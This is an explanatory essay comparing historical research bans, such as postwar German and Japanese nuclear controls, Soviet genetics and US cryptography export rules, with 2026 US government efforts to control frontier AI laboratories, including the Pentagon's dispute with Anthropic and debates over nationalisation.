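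The British, who had shaped much of the law, had never thought the Allies could monitor all research. Stamm-Kuhlmann's *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration 1945-1955* quotes a cabinet paper of November 1945, signed by the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, which recommended controlling only particular dangerous fields and giving other research "free play". British experts warned that trying to supervise all research would defeat its own purpose.

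Another British official doubted that anyone could separate peaceful from military research. He argued that if the Allies banned scientists from anything, they should bar those who had done military research from all scientific work. Otherwise, he reasoned, these men would keep in practice on peaceful inventions and return to military work when the troops left. The Control Council instead stated in Article VI that past work on weapons was not in itself a ground for dismissal, though the article did remove senior scientists who had been active Nazis.

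That decision helped to preserve German physics. Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg came back from internment in Britain and ran major institutions. The Control Council also decided to dissolve the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, but according to Oexle's *British Roots of the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, nobody carried out the dissolution. With British help, the society's scientists founded the Max Planck Society in the British zone in September 1946, and all three Western powers had recognised it by July 1949. The American military governor, Lucius Clay, read Law No. 25 strictly, but he objected mainly to the old society's central administration and told Hahn that he did not intend to outlaw research.

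### How long the German ban lasted

Enforcement weakened as the Western powers began to worry more about the Soviet Union than about Germany. In *Pushed into Pragmatism*, a study of British policy based on government archives, Hall (2017) concludes that Law No. 25 seriously limited science in Germany and threatened its economic recovery. (Hall lists electromagnetic, infrared and acoustic research as needing permission, though the law banned such research outright for some purposes.) The British branch that monitored German research soon argued for conditions that would let it develop on the right lines. By November 1946 officials were proposing that British departments and firms give contracts to German laboratories, partly to keep scientists out of trouble.

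The ban also pushed scientists abroad, since those who could not work in their field at home had good reason to accept a foreign offer. In a May 1946 report quoted by Hall, British intelligence feared that an alliance of "German brainpower and Russian resources" might be the most important result of the occupation. The countries that had signed the law were also hiring German specialists. As Stamm-Kuhlmann points out, German weapons experts were building rockets and jet fighters for the great powers in both East and West, so part of the prohibited research simply continued abroad.

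The Western powers kept control of nuclear energy in West Germany after most other research had become freer. When the state was founded in 1949, the occupation statute reserved their authority over disarmament, "including related fields of scientific research" (Federal Register, 1949). In March 1954 a British minister told Parliament that the three powers still controlled atomic energy there under a separate measure, Allied Law No. 22 (Hansard, 1954). Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised in 1952 to legislate against atomic weapons, and against producing or importing nuclear fuel except in very small quantities.

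The controls are usually said to have ended on 5 May 1955, when West Germany became sovereign under the *Protocol on the Termination of the Occupation Regime*, published by the UK Foreign Office in 1959. The Military Security Board, which had supervised research for the Western powers, closed. But according to *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation*, the Allied ban on making uranium metal and building reactors formally remained in force until 1 January 1960, when a German law expressly lifted it.

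By then nobody was obeying it. The Technical University of Munich's *40 Jahre Atom-Ei Garching* (1997) records that Germany's first reactor, an American design, began operating on 31 October 1957 after a remarkably short licensing period. *Im Widerstreit der Meinungen* (Gleitsmann, 1988) describes how Munich and Karlsruhe competed fiercely to host a national reactor station from 1952 to 1955, while Allied controls still applied. Heisenberg wanted it in Munich, but Adenauer's government chose Karlsruhe. The economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, expected an industrial district with 100,000 workers to grow up around it.

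A comparison with France suggests how much the ban delayed German reactor research. German troops had occupied France for four years, yet Joliot-Curie's group had a heavy-water reactor running in December 1948, nearly nine years before Munich did. Law No. 25 explains only part of that gap, since Germany was also poor and divided and had lost scientists. The damage did not last, however. In 1961 Karlsruhe started a German-built reactor that used natural uranium and heavy water, as the Uranium Club had intended, and in 1968 Siemens won a contract to build a nuclear power station in Argentina.

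### Japan's cyclotrons

American forces in Japan destroyed the two cyclotrons that Yoshio Nishina had built at the Riken research institute in Tokyo. The larger was among the most powerful in the world. Nishina, who had studied with Niels Bohr, had also led a small uranium project for the Japanese army, which got no further than early experiments on enrichment. In September 1945, an occupation order prohibited research into large-scale separation of uranium-235. Nishina then asked to use his cyclotrons for biology and medicine, and the occupation authorities at first agreed.

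On 24 November 1945 American soldiers began taking apart the cyclotrons at Riken. They sank the pieces in Tokyo Bay. Other units destroyed the machines in Osaka and an unfinished one in Kyoto. By the usual count, the Americans destroyed five cyclotrons in all. Physicists could use these machines to produce radioactive isotopes and measure the properties of nuclei, but the machines could not have made enough material for a bomb.

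American physicists protested at once, and some compared destroying the cyclotrons to burning a library. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, admitted it was a mistake. General Groves's office had sent the order in Patterson's name without consulting scientists who could have explained what a cyclotron was for. The officials enforcing the ban on nuclear weapons research could not tell what it covered, although the United States had more nuclear physicists than any other country.

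The admission did not lead to a milder policy. In December 1946 the American government had a draft policy ready for the Far Eastern Commission, the body through which the wartime allies set occupation policy. According to the U.S. State Department, the draft covered fundamental research and university teaching in nuclear physics as well as applied work, and would have allowed mining and refining of radioactive materials only case by case. Early in 1947 the commission prohibited atomic energy research in Japan. The German law did not restrict teaching and permitted basic research after notification.

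The prohibition ended with the occupation in April 1952, after experimenters had lost about seven years. Riken had a small new cyclotron by the end of that year, and Japan's first reactor, which like Munich's came from the United States, started in August 1957. Theoretical physics had flourished during the prohibition because theorists could still work with paper and colleagues. In Tokyo just after the war, when food was scarce, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga did much of the work on quantum electrodynamics for which he later shared a Nobel Prize.

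### Soviet genetics

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a peasant family, led the Soviet campaign against genetics, which had nothing to do with weapons. He claimed that plants could pass on traits they had acquired from their environment, and promised to improve harvests quickly. He denounced genetics as bourgeois and idealist. His most eminent opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison in 1943. Even so, Soviet geneticists went on teaching and publishing until 1948.

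Lysenko addressed the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences in the summer of 1948, in a speech that Stalin had edited. On the last day of the session, 7 August, he announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. No statute made genetics illegal, and this announcement was the closest thing to a formal ban. From then on, anyone who defended genetics was opposing the party, and several geneticists recanted at the session.

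Within weeks the ministry of higher education and the Academy of Sciences issued orders to dismiss geneticists, close their laboratories and withdraw their textbooks. Staff destroyed stocks of the fruit flies used in experiments. By a common estimate, about 3,000 biologists, not all of them geneticists, lost their posts or were demoted.

The ban on genetics worked because the state was the only employer, the only publisher and the only source of research money. A dismissed geneticist needed no scarce equipment and could keep fruit flies at home in milk bottles, fed on mashed fruit, but could not earn a living from the research, train students or publish the results.

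Some geneticists, like Timofeev-Resovsky in the Urals, managed to continue under the protection of the atomic project, which needed research on how radiation damages heredity. In the 1950s Igor Kurchatov let geneticists work at his nuclear institute in Moscow. The government depended on physicists, which gave them influence that Lysenko's opponents lacked. Ideologists had planned a similar conference against "idealism" in physics for March 1949, but it never took place. According to a story Soviet physicists told later, Kurchatov had warned Beria that the bomb could not be built without relativity and quantum mechanics.

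Official support for Lysenko outlasted Stalin because Nikita Khrushchev also admired him, and it ended only after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. For sixteen years Soviet universities had taught almost no genetics. In that time James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, and others began to decipher the genetic code. Communist governments in Eastern Europe and China imitated the policy for a while. Elsewhere its only effect was to remove a strong competitor, since Soviet genetics had been among the best in the world in the 1920s.

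### Cryptography

American officials tried to control who could publish, patent and export cryptography, the science of secret codes, but they never banned research on it. Controlling it was easy until the 1970s, because the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, employed most of the experts. A 1954 law let the government treat encryption equipment as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime.

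In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical system, RSA. In a small example, the recipient chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31.

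The recipient can use the primes to work out a private number, 7. It works because 7 times the published 3 is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into its primes could do the same, but nobody knows a practical way to split a product of several hundred digits with an ordinary computer.

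The NSA could not stop cryptography research by controlling a material, because the research didn't depend on one. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association organising a cryptography conference that its speakers might be breaking export laws. The conference went ahead. In 1978 the Patent Office used a successor to the wartime patent law to impose secrecy orders on a cipher device by a professor in Wisconsin and a voice scrambler by inventors in Seattle. Both orders became public, caused an outcry and were lifted within months. From 1981 the NSA relied on authors voluntarily sending it their papers before publication.

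Secrecy had already failed to preserve a head start. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, discovered the principle of public-key encryption in 1970 and a version of RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997, but outsiders had discovered them independently by about 1977.

Export controls lasted longer because companies, unlike professors, had products to sell abroad. In the 1990s American firms could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. In 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted with such a key in eight days by trying possible keys on idle computers at his institute and elsewhere. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. Foreign companies were free to sell software with keys that long, and American companies complained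 of losing customers.

Programmers also found ways round the rules. Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program as a book, since the rules did not restrict exports of books, and readers overseas could scan it. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have provided strong encryption while letting the government keep copies of the keys, but hardly anyone bought it.

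Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he would need an arms dealer's licence to publish his encryption program. In 1996 a federal court agreed with him that computer source code is a form of speech. The case did not settle the question, although people often cite it as if it had. An appeal panel upheld the ruling in 1999, but the appeal court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government removed most of the restrictions, at least as much because of commercial pressure as because of the constitution.

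Export controls on cryptography probably did little harm to the science, which grew quickly while they were in force, but they did more harm to users. Programs written in the 1990s included deliberately weak ciphers so that they could be exported, and some of that code stayed in use. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force connections to many websites to use these weak ciphers.

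### Comparing the cases

| Case | Physical bottleneck | People able to do the work | Enforcement abroad | Cost to the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear monopoly, 1946–54 | Fissionable material and the plants to make it | Thousands, mostly from the wartime project | None; the Soviet Union and Britain built bombs | No private power reactors for eight years |
| Germany, 1946–55 | Reactors, uranium metal, heavy water | Fewer than a hundred in the wartime project | Complete inside Germany, but the Allies hired its scientists | First reactor nearly nine years after France's |
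| Japan, 1945–52 | Cyclotrons and uranium | A few university and institute groups | Complete inside Japan | About seven years of experimental work |
| Soviet genetics, 1948–64 | None | Hundreds or more, all employed by the state | Some imitation by allied governments | Most of a generation of researchers |
| US cryptography, 1970s–2000 | None | Anyone with mathematical training and a computer | Very little | Small for research, larger for the security of products |

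Physical bottlenecks explain much of this pattern. Officials can measure plutonium and see a reactor building, but they cannot tell what a mathematician is thinking about. Restricting a material or machine works only if the weapon depends on it. The soldiers who wrecked the Japanese cyclotrons destroyed large, visible machines that were of little use for making a bomb.

Soviet genetics shows that a government can suppress a field without a physical bottleneck if it controls jobs, journals and university places. Almost no democratic government could control all three. American cryptographers, for example, had independent universities to work in, companies that wanted their results and courts where they could sue.

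The effect of how many people have the relevant knowledge is harder to isolate. Nuclear physics had both scarce materials and few specialists, while cryptography had neither, so comparing them doesn't show which condition mattered more. The number of people with the knowledge also changes over time. In 1951 only a small group of weapons physicists understood how to build a hydrogen bomb, but by 1979 a freelance writer and a programmer could each work out the outline from open sources.

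No government on the list could enforce its rules in a country it did not occupy. The Allies had complete legal power over German laboratories only because they had won the war, and even then their competition for German scientists undermined the ban.

These cases are also famous partly because something went dramatically wrong. A ban that prevented a field from developing would leave few scientists to complain and little for historians to study, so the list may make bans look less effective than they are.

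The damage depended most on what the state took away. Germany and Japan lost machines for about a decade but kept most of their physicists, and both had substantial nuclear industries within twenty years of the end of the controls. The Soviet Union lost teachers and the students they would have trained, and its genetics never regained the position it had held in the 1920s. Waldinger's comparison of bombing and dismissals at German universities also suggests that losing scientists does more lasting damage than losing facilities.

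## What do the precedents say about a government takeover of AI laboratories?

Neither of the two most cited wartime precedents involved seizing a large private industry. In 1939 the German army took over a small academic field, most of whose members already worked for the state. The American government funded the Manhattan Project from an early stage, so it had no existing industry to seize. The history is more useful for judging the partial controls that the American government began using in 2026.

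As of December that year, the government owned no frontier AI laboratory, meaning a company or institute that develops the most capable general-purpose models. But it had excluded one laboratory from military work, caused that laboratory to withdraw two models for 18 days, and discussed taking shares in several companies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The excluded laboratory was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2025, it and three other companies each signed a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department originally accepted those terms, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). But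 in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday evening to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would require other military suppliers to certify that they did not use Claude, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic adapt the model to the military's needs. Rozenshtein finds the threats hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

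Anthropic refused. That Friday, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth chose to label the company a supply-chain risk. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August, a judge in California struck down one designation and found that the department had violated the company's constitutional rights. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute behind that designation concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which did not fit a company enforcing its contract in good faith.

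In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute also covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought its motives irrelevant. The ruling applies only to Defense Department work, but all the leading laboratories train their models to refuse some requests, so the department could probably use the same argument against any of them.

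Losing the contract cost Anthropic little directly. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February and more than $47 billion in May. Paul Harteck had gone to the German army in 1939 because nobody else would pay for his research, but Anthropic had plenty of other customers, so the Pentagon could not control it by withholding money.

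An export order had more effect. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The company disabled both for every customer until the department lifted the order on 30 June. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that, as a result, other countries renewed efforts to depend less on American technology.

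### What the law lets officials compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. Its least controversial power lets the government require a company to fill defence orders before any others. For Anthropic, that would mean selling the military the same Claude it sells everyone else, but sooner. The Act also allows the president to make a company accept a defence contract, and to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein describes these broader powers as largely untested.

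Whether they covered Hegseth's demand depends on what counts as a new product. If the Pentagon wanted Claude unchanged but without the contractual limits, officials could argue that they were buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favours the government here.

If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in refusals, the government's case would be weaker. The regulations normally let a company turn down a defence order for something it does not supply. Forced retraining might also infringe the company's freedom of speech, if courts treated training decisions as editorial choices.

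Officials may not need to win these arguments, because a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour. That possibility alarmed critics with quite different politics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said Congress had not passed the Act to help officials "extort American companies". Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence. The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the extension in force during the dispute ran only to September 2026.

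None of these powers transfers ownership. The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. Congress could pass a law to seize AI companies, but the Constitution would require fair compensation. In June 2026 investors were discussing values of about a trillion dollars each for OpenAI and Anthropic. At that price, one company would cost nearly thirty times as much as the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation.

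### Shares, promises and task forces

A government can also acquire part of a company. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) described a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and said Anthropic was not taking part. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted Trump as saying that a partnership with the companies "would be a beautiful thing". The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company.

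The control that shares give a government depends on the rights attached to them. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions proposals for nonvoting shares, which would pay citizens part of the profits, and for golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threatened public safety. Nonvoting shares would give officials no say over research. A golden share might bring in no money, but it would come closer to a takeover because its holder could stop a project. Owning half of a company's voting shares would be close to nationalisation, but it would not create a monopoly, since other companies could still compete.

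The commitments companies made in the autumn gave the government less power than any of these. On 29 September the main laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed consumers, religious organisations and AI companies among the groups the force would consult. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) named Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

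The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's coordinator for prosecutions and civil cases involving AI and its main contact with Clayton's force. As described, both bodies coordinate and consult, and neither directs research. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, did use legal compulsion in October, when it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

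By then company leaders were asking for binding rules. On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He argued that large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot.

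Congress had passed no such law by early December, but the Democrats had just won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and that a House Democrat was reworking a bill on safety incidents and audits. A group of business leaders wanted the government to have the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

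The same roundup describes a case of political control that required no law. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, during a scandal with national security implications. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vance pressed the directors to reconsider, and within a week Huang was chief executive again.

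| Means of control | What the government gains | Position in December 2026 | A precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Ownership or direct command | Not used | US steel mills, 1952 |
| Equity stake | Profits, and votes or vetoes if the shares carry them | Under discussion | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Contract | A service on agreed terms, or the power to exclude a supplier | Pentagon ban on Anthropic in force | Vannevar Bush's wartime research contracts |
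| Legal order | Power to compel or forbid a particular act | Used against Anthropic in June, then lifted | Wartime secrecy orders on patents |
| Voluntary promise | Whatever the companies choose to do | White House accord | The physicists' agreement to withhold papers on fission |

### The case for a takeover

The best-known forecast of a state project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could safely handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or protect it from foreign spies. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site, but he did not expect the government to buy the laboratories outright. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with the aircraft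 makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

In the same year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI as capable as people across all kinds of work. Its detailed recommendations were more modest than that name suggests. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies under the defence production rules.

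Both proposals are closer to the real Manhattan Project than to its popular image, since Du Pont and the other operators also stayed private and worked under contract. But the government owned the main plants in the 1940s, so Congress could easily turn them into a legal monopoly in 1946. AI companies own or rent their data centres, so a government that only bought their services would have no comparable facilities to keep.

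The Manhattan Project also had a definite product. Its scientists could tell whether a reactor sustained a chain reaction and whether a bomb exploded. There is no agreed test for human-level AI, so the managers of a government AI project could not easily know when to stop or whether a contractor had succeeded. The German uranium project lacked a definite product too.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for full public ownership, but only if investors lose confidence in the companies. They argue that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give away models that are nearly as good. Under their plan, if the companies collapsed, the government would split each one into something like a national laboratory for research and a regulated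 public utility that runs the data centres. The models would then serve the public instead of shareholders or advertisers.

This plan avoids the worst legal and financial obstacles, since a failed company is cheap and its owners have little reason to resist. Failure looked unlikely in 2026, at least for Anthropic, whose revenue more than tripled between February and May, though Schneier and Sanders doubt that the business will ever make a lasting profit. A collapse would also make it hard to keep a research team together, because the staff would be looking for other jobs before the government had agreed on a price.

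The takeover plan would bring salaries in line with the civil service and invite employees who object to go elsewhere. Its own precedent offers a better model. Scientists at Los Alamos worked for the University of California, and contractors still run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. One advantage is that the government can own a laboratory without putting its scientists on government pay scales.

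The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) would nationalize AI companies without waiting for a market crash. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a country cannot leave to oligarchs. He starts from Anthropic's view that regulators should block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he treats as permission to harm the first 50.

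Governments kept nuclear weapons out of private hands by locking up plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chips needed to train a frontier model. But anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it with far less equipment. Nationalising the companies would give the government control of future training in the United States, but not of models that people had already downloaded or that foreign laboratories had made.

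Kim offers a peaceful precedent, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that generates electricity. The American government began building a dam on the Tennessee River during the First World War to power an explosives plant. Henry Ford tried to acquire the site in 1921, but Congress turned him down, and the TVA later took it over. As with the bomb, the government kept something it had built. A closer parallel came in 1939, when the TVA and local governments bought out the private Tennessee Electric Power Company for about $79 million. Agreeing on a price would be much harder for an AI company whose best model may be obsolete within the year than it was for a utility whose product had hardly changed in decades.

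### The case against

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours free markets, rejects every form of public ownership. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls full ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He says both rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competition. He replies that markets reveal which ideas work, whereas if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would deal with the risks through general taxes and regulations instead.

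German physics gives some support to Thierer's argument. Once the army had settled on heavy water for its reactors, no German group with enough material was free to try graphite. In a competitive industry, somebody might have tried it. But the Manhattan Project was also a state programme, and it had enough money to pursue two kinds of bomb and more than one way of enriching uranium at once.

The research that Bush's office funded fits Thierer's argument less well. Officials chose the problems, and patenting in the fields they supported grew faster than elsewhere for decades after the war. But they left the scientists with their existing employers, and most of the restrictions ended in 1945. The worst political damage came in Soviet genetics, where the state employed everyone in the field. A government that owned one of several AI companies would have less power to enforce a mistake than one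 that owned them all.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) criticises the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. She notes that it has become common in government, where Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. She points out that a nuclear weapon does harm when a leader orders its use, whereas an AI model does harm after a company releases it to the public and some of its many users misuse it.

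Gibbons accepts one part of the analogy. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide almost alone to release models that might eventually harm millions. She thinks it is dangerous to give any individual so much responsibility, and most Americans dislike the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. This is a problem for Ackerman's proposal, since nationalisation could move the decision from a chief executive to a president. Whether that reduced the danger would depend on who else had to agree to a release.

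Another objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast is that the United States is unlikely to gather frontier AI into a single project, whether or not it should. Some AI governance researchers argued this in 2024. They did not rule out full nationalisation but thought it would be a last resort, because frontier AI had attracted more than a trillion dollars of private money and companies such as Google had built it into the rest of their business. They expected officials to add controls one at a time instead, such as inspectors inside the laboratories, limits on customers, seats on company boards and approval for large training runs. Like Thierer, they called this process "soft nationalisation", but they used the term for a much wider range of measures.

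The events of 2026 fit this prediction better than Aschenbrenner's, although the date he gave has not yet passed. Within ten months the government tried a procurement ban, an export order, subpoenas and a voluntary accord, and discussed taking shares. But the controls did not accumulate steadily. Commerce withdrew its export order after 18 days, and a court threw out one of the Pentagon's two designations. The researchers had also expected officials to avoid holding back American companies during competition with China, which does not fit well with the export order that led Anthropic to disable its newest models.

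### Which German failures could happen again?

Authority over AI in Washington is already divided. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, in collaboration with the government, released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders, and three days later the Commerce Department restricted it. The Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, while the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing for other agencies, had put Claude back in its catalogue after a court order. Authority over uranium research in Germany was similarly divided among the army, the Education Ministry and the Post Office, which ran competing projects.

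Some of this division is useful. A court independent of the Pentagon protected Anthropic's right to criticise it, and German physicists had no such court. The damage in Germany came when nobody could or would decide which group should get the scarce uranium and heavy water. Abraham Esau was formally in charge but could not enforce his decisions. Clayton could end up in a similar position if his force can advise departments but not settle their disputes. General Groves succeeded because he controlled the budget, the sites and the supplies.

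Deadlines are a problem under both public and private ownership. The German army dropped its uranium project in 1942 because it wanted results within about nine months. A private laboratory has to earn back the cost of a model before a newer one replaces it, so it has a reason to shorten safety tests. It can still decide to wait, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. A government takeover could remove the commercial pressure, but it would bring political deadlines. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, and control of Congress changes hands in January 2027. A publicly owned laboratory might have to change its research programme after every election.

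The scattering of materials mattered in Germany because a reactor below a certain size cannot sustain a chain reaction, so neither of two groups with half the necessary heavy water could build a working one. That reason does not apply to AI, where several companies have each assembled enough chips to train a frontier model. Merging their data centres would allow larger training runs, and Schneier and Sanders think it would save energy by ending duplicate runs. It would also leave fewer independent teams to notice a mistake. In Germany, no colleague corrected Heisenberg's mistaken belief that a reactor would regulate itself.

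The greatest risk of a takeover would be losing staff. The German army lost Peter Debye by demanding that he become a German citizen, and American laboratories employ many researchers from abroad. A secret government project would probably exclude some of them, and the June export order, which covered foreign nationals even inside the United States, suggests how broad the exclusion might be. Others might leave over pay or principle. According to Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic already believed by November 2026 that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

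Private laboratories also lose researchers, but mostly to one another, so the field keeps their skills. If the government owned every laboratory in the country, a researcher who resigned would have to change fields or emigrate, and the German dismissals of 1933 suggest that such losses can harm a field for decades. Groves gave up the idea of putting the Los Alamos scientists in uniform because he needed people who could refuse to come. AI researchers can also refuse, as long as someone else will hire them.

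## What do the precedents say about races and secrecy in AI research?

Many physicists chose to work on the American bomb because they thought Germany might build one first. In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, warned that AI experts could make the same mistake about a rival country. A short version of his argument appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*.

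Belfield describes how fear of a German bomb led Leo Szilard to urge the American government to support fission research in 1939, although he had tried to keep the chain reaction secret and would campaign against nuclear weapons after the war. Germany never attempted anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project. (The article repeats the common mistake that Hitler decided against such a project in June 1942.) The American project therefore had no German bomb to deter. Belfield concludes that its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, since the United States would have found it hard to justify spending 0.4 per cent of its national income on one weapon in peacetime. Secrecy helped the mistaken belief in a race persist, because scientists who doubted it could not say so.

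His other main case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the air force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1961. An intelligence estimate that year put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Because the government classified the new estimate above top secret, many people who had relied on the old figures never saw it.

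Belfield advises experts to find out whether a rival is really racing before they support a crash programme, and to be wary when officials insist on secrecy. He also reminds them that no such programme can succeed without their help.

### What the Allies knew about Germany

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes a June memo by Arthur Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, Compton wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton assumed, without any intelligence about Germany, that its physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but notes that it also helped Compton argue for speeding up his own project.

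The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a scientific editor who spied for them. They found it suspiciously easy to follow Werner Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. They concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Wellerstein dates this conclusion to the end of 1943, while a 1994 Federation of American Scientists review of the atomic scientists' choices dates it to that summer. When Michael Perrin, a British intelligence adviser, told General Groves, Groves answered, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you."

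Groves gave his reasons in a letter of January 1944. He agreed that a German weapon was unlikely, but the evidence for this was indirect, and he had received repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. He would not treat the question as settled until someone explained those reports away. His caution was defensible because such a weapon could destroy a city, but hardly any evidence could meet his standard of proof while Germany was still fighting.

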